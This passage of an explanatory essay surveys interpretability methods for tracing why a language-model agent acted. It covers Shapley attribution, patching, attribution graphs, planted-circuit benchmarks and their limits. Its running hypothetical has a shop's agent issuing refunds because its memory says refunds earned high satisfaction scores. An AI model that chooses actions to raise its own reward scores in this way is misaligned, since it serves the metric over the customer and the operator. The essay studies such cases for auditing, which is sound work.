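Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where both heads have to work. With an AND gate, ablating either head stops the refund, and restoring only one doesn't produce it. Researchers who don't know which arrangement they have can try both ablating and restoring heads.

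Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a way to divide the credit so that it adds up. They imagine that components join one at a time in every possible order, and give each component its average contribution on joining. If $N$ is the set of $n$ components and $v(S)$ is the value of $\Delta$ when only the components in $S$ are working, component $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

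Two heads can join in two orders. If A joins first, it raises the score from $-1.0$ to $+2.0$, a contribution of 3.0, and B adds nothing. If B joins first, the contributions are reversed. Each head's average contribution is 1.5, and the two averages sum to the correct total of 3.0.

The division is fair, but it doesn't show whether both heads are necessary, which an engineer would want to know. When both are necessary, whichever joins second contributes 3.0, so each again averages 1.5.

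| Credit for head A | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating A alone | 0 | 3.0 |
| Restoring A alone | 3.0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An engineer who disabled head A to prevent further refunds would succeed in one case and fail in the other, and could not tell from the Shapley values which case applied. Ablation tests whether the refund would have happened without A. Denoising tests whether A's activation could have caused it in the other run. Shapley values divide the effect among the heads once someone has decided that it must be divided. If someone says that head A was "50% responsible" without naming the measure, nobody else can check the claim.

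Gradient-based methods have the same ambiguity. In the run with the note, a small change to A has no effect while B is fully active, so attribution patching assigns A zero if researchers take the gradient in that run. Integrated gradients assign each head 1.5 if both change together along the path and affect the output in the same way, but they assign A zero if only A changes while B stays fully active.

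Shapley values also require by far the most computation of these measures. An exact calculation needs a pass for every subset of components, or more than $10^{317}$ passes for 1,056 components. Researchers can sample random orders of the components instead, but a single order takes about as much computation as ablating each component once.

### Heads that step in for others

In the OR case, both heads were working all along. Some models also have backup heads, which do little until another head fails. In the standard example, the model should continue sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda describe a backup head that becomes active and supplies the name when researchers ablate one of the heads that normally supply it. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes important components look unimportant.

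In work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. They argue that the original head can still be found, because the remaining 30% is a fairly large effect. But ablation would still understate how much the head contributed. Suppose a head in the shop's model contributes 2.0 to $\Delta$ and has such a backup. Ablating it lowers the score by only 0.6, so it would seem less important than a head that contributes 0.8 and has no backup.

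Direct logit attribution would credit the first head with 2.0, because it measures what the head wrote in the undisturbed run. The gap between 2.0 and 0.6 suggests that something compensated. Shapley values do worse than usual, because if a backup can replace a head completely, the scores for the four possible combinations are the same as in the OR case, and the backup receives 1.5 for a refund to which it contributed nothing. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose, since the backup is irrelevant to explaining what happened but has to be disabled too to prevent the next refund.

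### Baselines and unnatural states

Every measure except direct logit attribution compares the model's run with a baseline. For the refund, the baseline was the same context without the note. Suppose the researchers had instead replaced the note with one recording high scores for tracking parcels, and $\Delta$ had then fallen to $-3.0$. The effect to be divided would be 5.0, and heads that respond to praise for tracking would receive a share of it.

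The baseline also determines which components patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two people but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country, since they do the same thing in both runs. In the refund example, both contexts contain the operator's instruction to maximise satisfaction, so the components that process it could be essential to the refund and still receive no credit.

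One reply is that explanations normally compare what happened with an alternative. "Why did the agent issue a refund?" usually means "Why did it do that rather than what it would have done in some other situation?", and the baseline specifies that situation. No baseline is neutral, and Bau Lab recommends that researchers justify the one they choose. This seems logically right to me, but it doesn't settle which baseline to choose in practice.

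*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

An intervention may also put the model into a state that no text would produce. After the patch at layer 20, for example, the last position carries the influence of a memory note, but the context that later heads attend to contains no such note. What the model does next may therefore reveal little about how it normally works. *Towards Best Practices* reports tentative evidence that some corruption methods cause abnormal behaviour of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that activations from a similar real prompt tend to disturb the model less than zeros or averages do. Using them reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the patched run still mixes activations from two different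 runs.

### What no complete attribution can guarantee

Completeness limits what an attribution can reveal. Suppose only the number of rewarded refunds in the agent's memory varies, and the actual number is two. In one invented model, $\Delta$ rises steadily from $-1.0$ with no refunds to $0.5$ with one and $2.0$ with two. In another, it also starts at $-1.0$, but rises to $4.0$ with one refund and falls to $2.0$ with two. A complete method with a baseline of no refunds must credit the memory with 3.0 in both models. Yet deleting one of the two entries would make a refund less likely in the first model and more likely in the second.

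Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved more generally in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably flexible models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions such as how the output responds to a small change in a feature. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear. The theorem is about inputs, but the reasoning extends to components, since the later layers are a function of the activations they receive.

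The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they usually do. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the exact question, then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. To find out what deleting one memory entry would do, the shop should delete the entry and look at $\Delta$.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even a perfect set of experiments might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many circuits (subsets of the network) that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed.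 They also started from two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for each in several places in the network.

One answer is that the differences may be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two distinct rules, and the tests separated them.

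So two auditors could give the bank different lists of connections and both be describing the same computation. That solves part of the problem, but incompatible algorithms can also fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues have shown this only for very small networks, and nobody has ruled it out for large ones. They suggest that people might accept several explanations as long as each one predicts behaviour or helps to control it. That could be enough for the shop, but the bank asked which of two grounds the agent had relied on, and conflicting explanations would not settle that.

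### Matching a model to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a hypothesized algorithm. For the shop, the algorithm might be "check whether past refunds earned high scores, and if so, issue a refund". Researchers look for the part of an activation that represents the intermediate result, here "past refunds earned high scores", and swap it between two runs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of swaps for which it does is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

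The intermediate result rarely sits in a single neuron, so researchers first train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. The proof's main further assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and can still lead to any output. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. In the paper's experiments, maps of this kind reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

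There are two replies. Sutter and colleagues themselves found that a map they tested had low accuracy on names absent from its training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and builds on this finding. It argues that a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much, and that a good explanation should predict what the system does in new circumstances.

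The other reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions. The 2025 paper regarded these as free of the problem, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers shows that simple maps can have it too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in an ordinary language model for an absurd rule, that a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"), and found it using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The model has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that pushes verbs towards the singular or plural. The map joined the two, so swapping the subject's gender also pushed the verb towards the singular or plural, although the model makes no such connection by itself.

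Sutter and colleagues found a less absurd case in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. A learned map seemed to locate this carried one in the model, because swapping it changed the answer by ten. But when the researchers removed the directions the map had identified, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. So the directions could control the answer, even though accuracy hardly depended on them. The researchers caution that self-repair could hide some of the damage.

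The dispute over such results goes back to at least 2024, when Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can work by activating a direction that is normally dormant, and argued that this creates an illusion of understanding. Wu and colleagues (not the group that studied tool calls) replied that using directions the later layers ignore isn't inherently misleading. One practical compromise is to test a proposed direction in several ways. If someone claims that a direction in the shop's model represents "refunds earn high scores", swapping it should change the agent's choice, removing it should weaken the preference for refunds, and both effects should appear with memory notes that weren't used to find the direction.

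### What an attribution has to state

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals should list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the chosen components cover all the relevant routes and that the patch doesn't activate others. None of the ten well-known papers Lin and Liu examined had a section devoted to such assumptions. A second check of 30 papers also found none, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would often not reveal such a section.

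To interpret the claim about the refund, a reader would need to know the metric, since the same patch restored 0.70, 0.79 or all of the effect depending on how the researchers measured it. The reader would also need to know the baseline, including whether the researchers deleted or replaced the note and in which direction they copied activations.

The definition of the unit matters just as much. "Layer 20" could mean the whole residual stream after that layer or only what the layer added. In circuits, the unit could be a component with all its outgoing connections or with only the selected ones. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

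Finally, the claim must specify the tested inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no conclusions about behaviour outside the tested prompts, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs by whether an explanation holds for them, instead of reporting a single average. An average restored share of 0.70 across 200 conversations could mean 0.70 in each, or 1.00 in 140 and 0 in the other 60. If all 200 were about delayed parcels, the figure would not show how the agent handles a request to return shoes.

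## Experiments on short tasks: following information through the layers

Suppose patching has shown that two heads matter for the refund, one in layer 12 and one in layer 22. The first might read the memory note and pass the result to the second, which then raises the score for `issue_refund`. Or the two might work separately, the first on the note and the second on the operator's instruction. Both heads would get a high patching score either way, but cutting the connection between them would block the note's influence only if the first head passes its result to the second.

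To trace a route, researchers therefore have to test or measure connections as well as components. They have often done this in models far smaller than those behind current agents.

### Blocking attention

Only attention heads move information between positions, so one obvious experiment is to stop one position from reading another and see whether the answer changes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this attention knockout. A head decides how much to read from each position by computing a score for it and putting all the scores through a softmax. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in layer $\ell$, the researchers add a term to the score in every head $j$ of that layer and set it to

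$$M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty,$$

which makes the weight on position $c$ exactly zero.

The experiment used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and a 48-layer version of GPT-2. Each model received about 1,200 sentences that it could complete correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". The experiment blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words. The block covered a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, that moved through the whole model.

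Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So the last position received the relation (ownership, in this example) first and the information about the subject later. This order was the same when the relation and the subject swapped places in the sentence.

Further experiments showed that the early feed-forward blocks add associated facts at the subject's final token before the last position reads the subject. The researchers converted the state at that token into words, as if it were the model's final state, and for "Iron Man" they got "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark", among others. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward blocks early in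 the model reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention at the same position reduced it by less than 30%.

At this stage the correct answer is one association among many, with an average rank of about 1,000 in the model's vocabulary. Attention heads in the upper layers then pick it out. In 68.2% of the sentences, at least one attention layer's output at the last position already had the eventual answer as its top word. When the researchers blocked the subject, the figure fell to 30.2%.

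For the shop, the equivalent experiment would stop the last position from reading the memory note and measure $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ fell only when the researchers blocked layers 15 to 20, the note's influence would be arriving directly in those layers. If $\Delta$ didn't change, the note could still have caused the refund, because its content might have moved to another position in an earlier layer and the last position could have read it there. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, which is one reason they block several layers at once. An agent's context has thousands of positions where the information could go.

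The sequence may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than the feed-forward blocks do. Gong and colleagues used a Qwen model in their experiments on tool calls, so an investigator could not assume that it retrieves facts as GPT-2 does. Finding where a fact is stored also does not show where to change it. Geva and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues, who edited facts in places other than those the usual methods had identified.

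### Changing a single connection

Activation patching replaces a component's output for every later part of the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which replaces it only for chosen later parts. To test whether head A directly influences head B, researchers run the model on two sentences and save A's output on each. They then rerun the model on the first sentence, but compute B's input using A's output from the second. The other heads between A and B keep their original outputs, so the change cannot reach B through them. After B, the model runs as usual, and the researchers measure how much the answer has changed.

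Wang and colleagues used this method on the task with the backup heads. GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, is given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to somebody. The correct next word is "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences, by an average of 3.56 across all of them. To make the second sentence in each pair, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones.

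The researchers started from the output and worked backwards. Three heads in the later layers had a large positive effect on the answer, and all three read mainly from "Mary" and copied what they read. To find out why these heads read from "Mary" and not "John", the researchers used path patching, which led them to four earlier heads that feed into the copying heads' queries and reduce their attention to "John". Those four heads relied on others that detect that "John" has already appeared in the sentence. The completed circuit has 26 heads. In the order the model runs them, they detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the remaining name.

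Surprisingly, the information that travelled along this route was mostly the position of the first "John", and much less the name itself. Giving the detecting heads' outputs a false position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the four suppressing heads, while changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8%. Wang and colleagues compare this to a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of data rather than the data itself. If the shop's model passed on the location of a memory entry in the same way, an investigator who searched the intermediate activations for the idea of a refund might find nothing.

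Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was enough to explain the behaviour. They replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, which removed the information about the particular names. The circuit alone gave "Mary" an average advantage of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They call this criterion faithfulness. It is a fairly weak test, because a simpler circuit without the backup heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model.

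The harder test was completeness. Let $F$ be the average advantage of the correct name, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For any set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the researchers remove $K$ from both and compute

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the circuit and the model should get worse by about the same amount. If the model has a second route that the circuit leaves out, the model will keep working while the circuit fails.

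Trying every set isn't feasible, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole groups of heads with the same function, and found small differences. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original advantage. So even this unusually detailed circuit left out something that matters under some kinds of damage. The sets that revealed the omission mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers usually could not interpret them.

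The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict an error. Because it relies on detecting a repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should cause mistakes. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

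The account also covers only attention heads. Removing any single feed-forward block after the first did little harm, but removing all of these blocks together made the model unable to do the task. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) later studied the same task in the same model and traced it through features, which are smaller units than heads.

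### Graphs of features

Feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle to tracing features. A feature usually combines many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda address this with transcoders, which are networks that take a feed-forward block's input and predict its output using only a few active features. A transcoder replaces a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation at one point in the model, so researchers can use transcoders to calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

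Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea across layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activity of the features in layer $\ell'$ and the matrices $W$ determine what they write. The team trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, with up to 30 million features for the latter.

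Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward blocks produces a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, after the team had excluded the easiest. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular output, so the team builds a separate version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, which makes the output match the original exactly. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run.

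With these frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t},$$

the activity of the first feature times the strength of its connection to the second. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. The resulting attribution graph starts at the tokens of the prompt, passes through features and ends at a possible next token. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They have edges going out but none coming in, so they affect the answer while nobody can trace where they came from.

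In one example, the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a route from each of the last three words to this output. "Digital", for instance, activates features for its first letter, which feed into features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

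### A small graph by hand

To rank routes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all the paths between them. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled edges, $A^2$ covers the paths with two edges, $A^3$ those with three, and so on, so the table of influences is

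$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Here is a graph for the refund with invented weights. Two features feed into the refund token. The first, "refunds earn high scores", supplies 0.5 of its input, and the second, "dissatisfied customer", supplies 0.2. An error node supplies the other 0.3. The features have inputs of their own, which gives five paths:

| Path to the refund token | Strength |
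|---|---|
| Memory note → "refunds earn high scores" → refund | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Operator's instruction → "refunds earn high scores" → refund | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Customer's message → "dissatisfied customer" → refund | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Error node → "dissatisfied customer" → refund | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Error node → refund | 0.30 |

The route from the memory note is more than six times as strong as the one from the customer's message. But only 0.56 of the total influence leads back to the text. The other 0.44 leads back to error nodes, so its original source is unknown, and some of it could have come from the customer's message. For one real prompt that the team offers as representative, the share leading back to the text was 0.61.

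Because the signs are gone, a strong path might have pushed for or against the refund, and an investigator has to check the original edges to find out which.

Real graphs are much larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain. People then label the features and group similar ones by hand, so the diagrams in the published examples depend on human judgement.

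### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed one route that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right but the last digit had changed, which is consistent with separate routes. Adding 9 to itself would also give a last digit of 8, but the team warns against reading much into that, since suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, while adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2.

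Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature, which is good evidence that the graphs capture real connections. However, when the team made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later and then diverged over the following layers. The tests were also easier to pass because the team usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed, so the tests could not detect errors caused by freezing them.

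In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure rests on their own judgement, and they knew the method better than anyone. It would be a poor success rate for someone required to explain every disputed refund, but the method could still help engineers who can choose which cases to study.

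Frozen attention is probably the most serious limitation for agents. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". That is correct but almost useless, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to option B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

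In the refund case, a graph could show that information moved from the memory note to the refund token, but not why the heads attended to the note instead of the customer's question about a delayed parcel. The shop may want to know why.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team found features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer, one has to explain why the "unable to answer" features were inactive. Similarly, the agent might have issued the refund because something suppressed a feature for "check the order first". That feature would not appear in the graph unless the investigator already suspected its role and added it.

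### Newer tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making these graphs on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then published replications and extensions with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The graphs still require a transcoder for each model, which takes considerable computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI, for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for the version with 9 billion.

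Later work has made training easier. *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, a set of slides by Jin and Harrasse from June 2026, presents CLT-Forge, a library that spreads the training over several processors. With eight processors, the developers could train 1.5 million features for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The slides also describe using cross-layer transcoders to study small models trained on five languages. On passages of 16 tokens, features in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages, which suggests that the models share some processing between languages.

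Anthropic published a different approach in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at position $t'$, which can be the same position or a later one. They average this over positions and a thousand prompts:

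$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then computing logits in the usual way gives a ranked list of words.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count. But the lens also produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On another prompt, the lens produced words indicating that the model had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions. The researchers argue that such representations work like the "global workspace" from one theory of the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

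The lens could help with tracing by showing intermediate steps in readable words. If "satisfaction" appeared while the shop's agent was reading the customer's message, an investigator would have a good place to intervene. But because the lens averages over a thousand prompts, it shows what an activation usually leads to, not how it had its effect in this conversation. The words are also unreliable in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

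### From one token to a whole action

An attribution graph explains one token, and a tool call may have thirty. The probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

It makes more sense to make a separate graph for each real choice, such as the token where the tool names diverge or the amount of the refund, than to graph every token and add up the influences. Many of the graphs for other tokens would be uninformative. Once the model has written `issue_`, for example, the graph for `refund` will probably lead mostly back to `issue_`.

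Written reasoning makes this harder. Suppose the agent wrote "refunds have worked well before" just before calling the tool. The graph for the tool call might end at those words, since they are now part of the context. The investigator would need more graphs to trace those words back to the memory note, and each could have its own error nodes and missing attention. If each of two graphs traced 0.6 of the influence back to the text, a route through both would account for at most 0.36.

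The prompts in these experiments were also very short. Geva et al. and Wang et al. used single sentences, and the acronym prompt has only five words, a bracket and the letter N. Even the multiple-choice question about the war is only a few lines long. An agent's context can exceed 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku had on average 235 active features per token in the team's largest transcoder, so a ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 active features and a 10,000-token context about 2.35 million. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the length.

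Ameisen and colleagues have a procedure for longer prompts. It starts at the output, traces back through only the most influential nodes, and stops after exploring a set number of them. It treats everything unexplored as error. This keeps the graph manageable but favours routes that pass through a few strong features. If the memory note had influenced the refund through hundreds of weak features, the procedure could count the note's contribution as error.

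## Tests on models whose answer is known in advance

Suppose one method traces the refund to the memory note and another traces it to the operator's instruction. Researchers can test both accounts by changing the model's activations, but if both pass, nobody can tell which is right. The shop's model learned to choose tools during training, and there is no record of how it chooses them to check the accounts against.

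Researchers can get around this by building models with a mechanism they chose. They then run an attribution method on such a model, without using their knowledge of the mechanism, and count the method's mistakes.

### Writing the mechanism into the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that act on each position separately into feed-forward blocks, and operations that gather values from other positions into attention heads. It places each operation in a layer after the operations it depends on, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

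One of the programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A feed-forward block writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers. The compiled model also has an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward block at the end that do nothing, so an attribution that credits either is wrong.

Compiled models don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never share dimensions, whereas variables in trained models often seem to. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts "x" tokens went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the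 original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The compressed model apparently stored each number's target position differently, so the known answer no longer fully described how it worked.

### Training a circuit into a model

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers, each to follow a known circuit. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the John-and-Mary circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

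The researchers first decide which components of the new model should carry out each step $V$ of the program. During training they take two inputs, $b$ and $s$, and run both the program $H$ and the model $L$ on $b$. In the program they replace the value of step $V$ with its value on $s$, and in the model they do the same to the matching components $\Pi(V)$. The training penalises any difference between the two results:

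$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\bigl(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; L_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\bigr).$$

This leaves a loophole, because components with no assigned step could still influence the output. A further penalty closes it. The researchers swap the activations of such a component $U$ and penalise any departure from the correct answer $y_b$:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\; L_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\bigr).$$

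Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data. When they left out the second penalty, components outside the planted circuit affected the output. Even with the penalty, some of these components affected the output when their activations were replaced with zeros (zero ablation). Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though the result could also reflect the known unreliability of zero ablation.

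Each method gives every connection in the model a score. The methods are graded by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit has a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On the 16 main models, the best method was ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them. Plain attribution patching on connections did poorly, but with integrated gradients it was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

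The planting itself may explain the poor result. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, so a method that relies on gradients could fail here and still work on an ordinary model. They argue that a method that can't recover circuits in such tiny models won't give faithful results in the largest ones. That is a reasonable presumption, but gradient-based methods may be exceptions.

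### A benchmark with mostly ordinary models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and on one model with a planted circuit. The tasks are the John-and-Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each of the benchmark's two tracks has a public leaderboard that scores submissions on private test data.

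The circuit localization track asks which connections matter for a task. Since the ordinary models have no answer key, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness instead. If $m$ is a difference between two logits, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component's activation replaced, then

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

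Suppose that in the shop's model $\Delta$ is 2.0, that it falls to $-1.0$ when researchers replace everything, and that a proposed circuit alone gives 1.4. The circuit recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 difference, so its faithfulness is 0.8. A circuit that omits a head which normally pushes against refunds might give 2.6, for a faithfulness of 1.2. Omitting the head may be fine for someone who wants the components that promote refunds, but it is an error for someone who wants to know how the model decides.

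Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores based on faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve, so faithfulness above 1 improves the score. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best and faithfulness above 1 worsens the score.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B, distance (lower is better) |
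|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | Too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients, over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients, over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

These figures are for the John-and-Mary task. Across all the tasks, attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs had the best average on both faithfulness scores. Information flow routes is a method that links two components when the output of one closely resembles the input of the other, without any interventions. It beat random circuits in most cases but did worse in three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

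Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, yet on the planted circuit it usually ranked the true connections below the false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have performed unevenly because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when several change together. The two results come from different models, so they don't prove that a faithful circuit can be wrong, but they are a good reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as a substitute for checking the circuit against a known answer.

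### Looking for a particular variable

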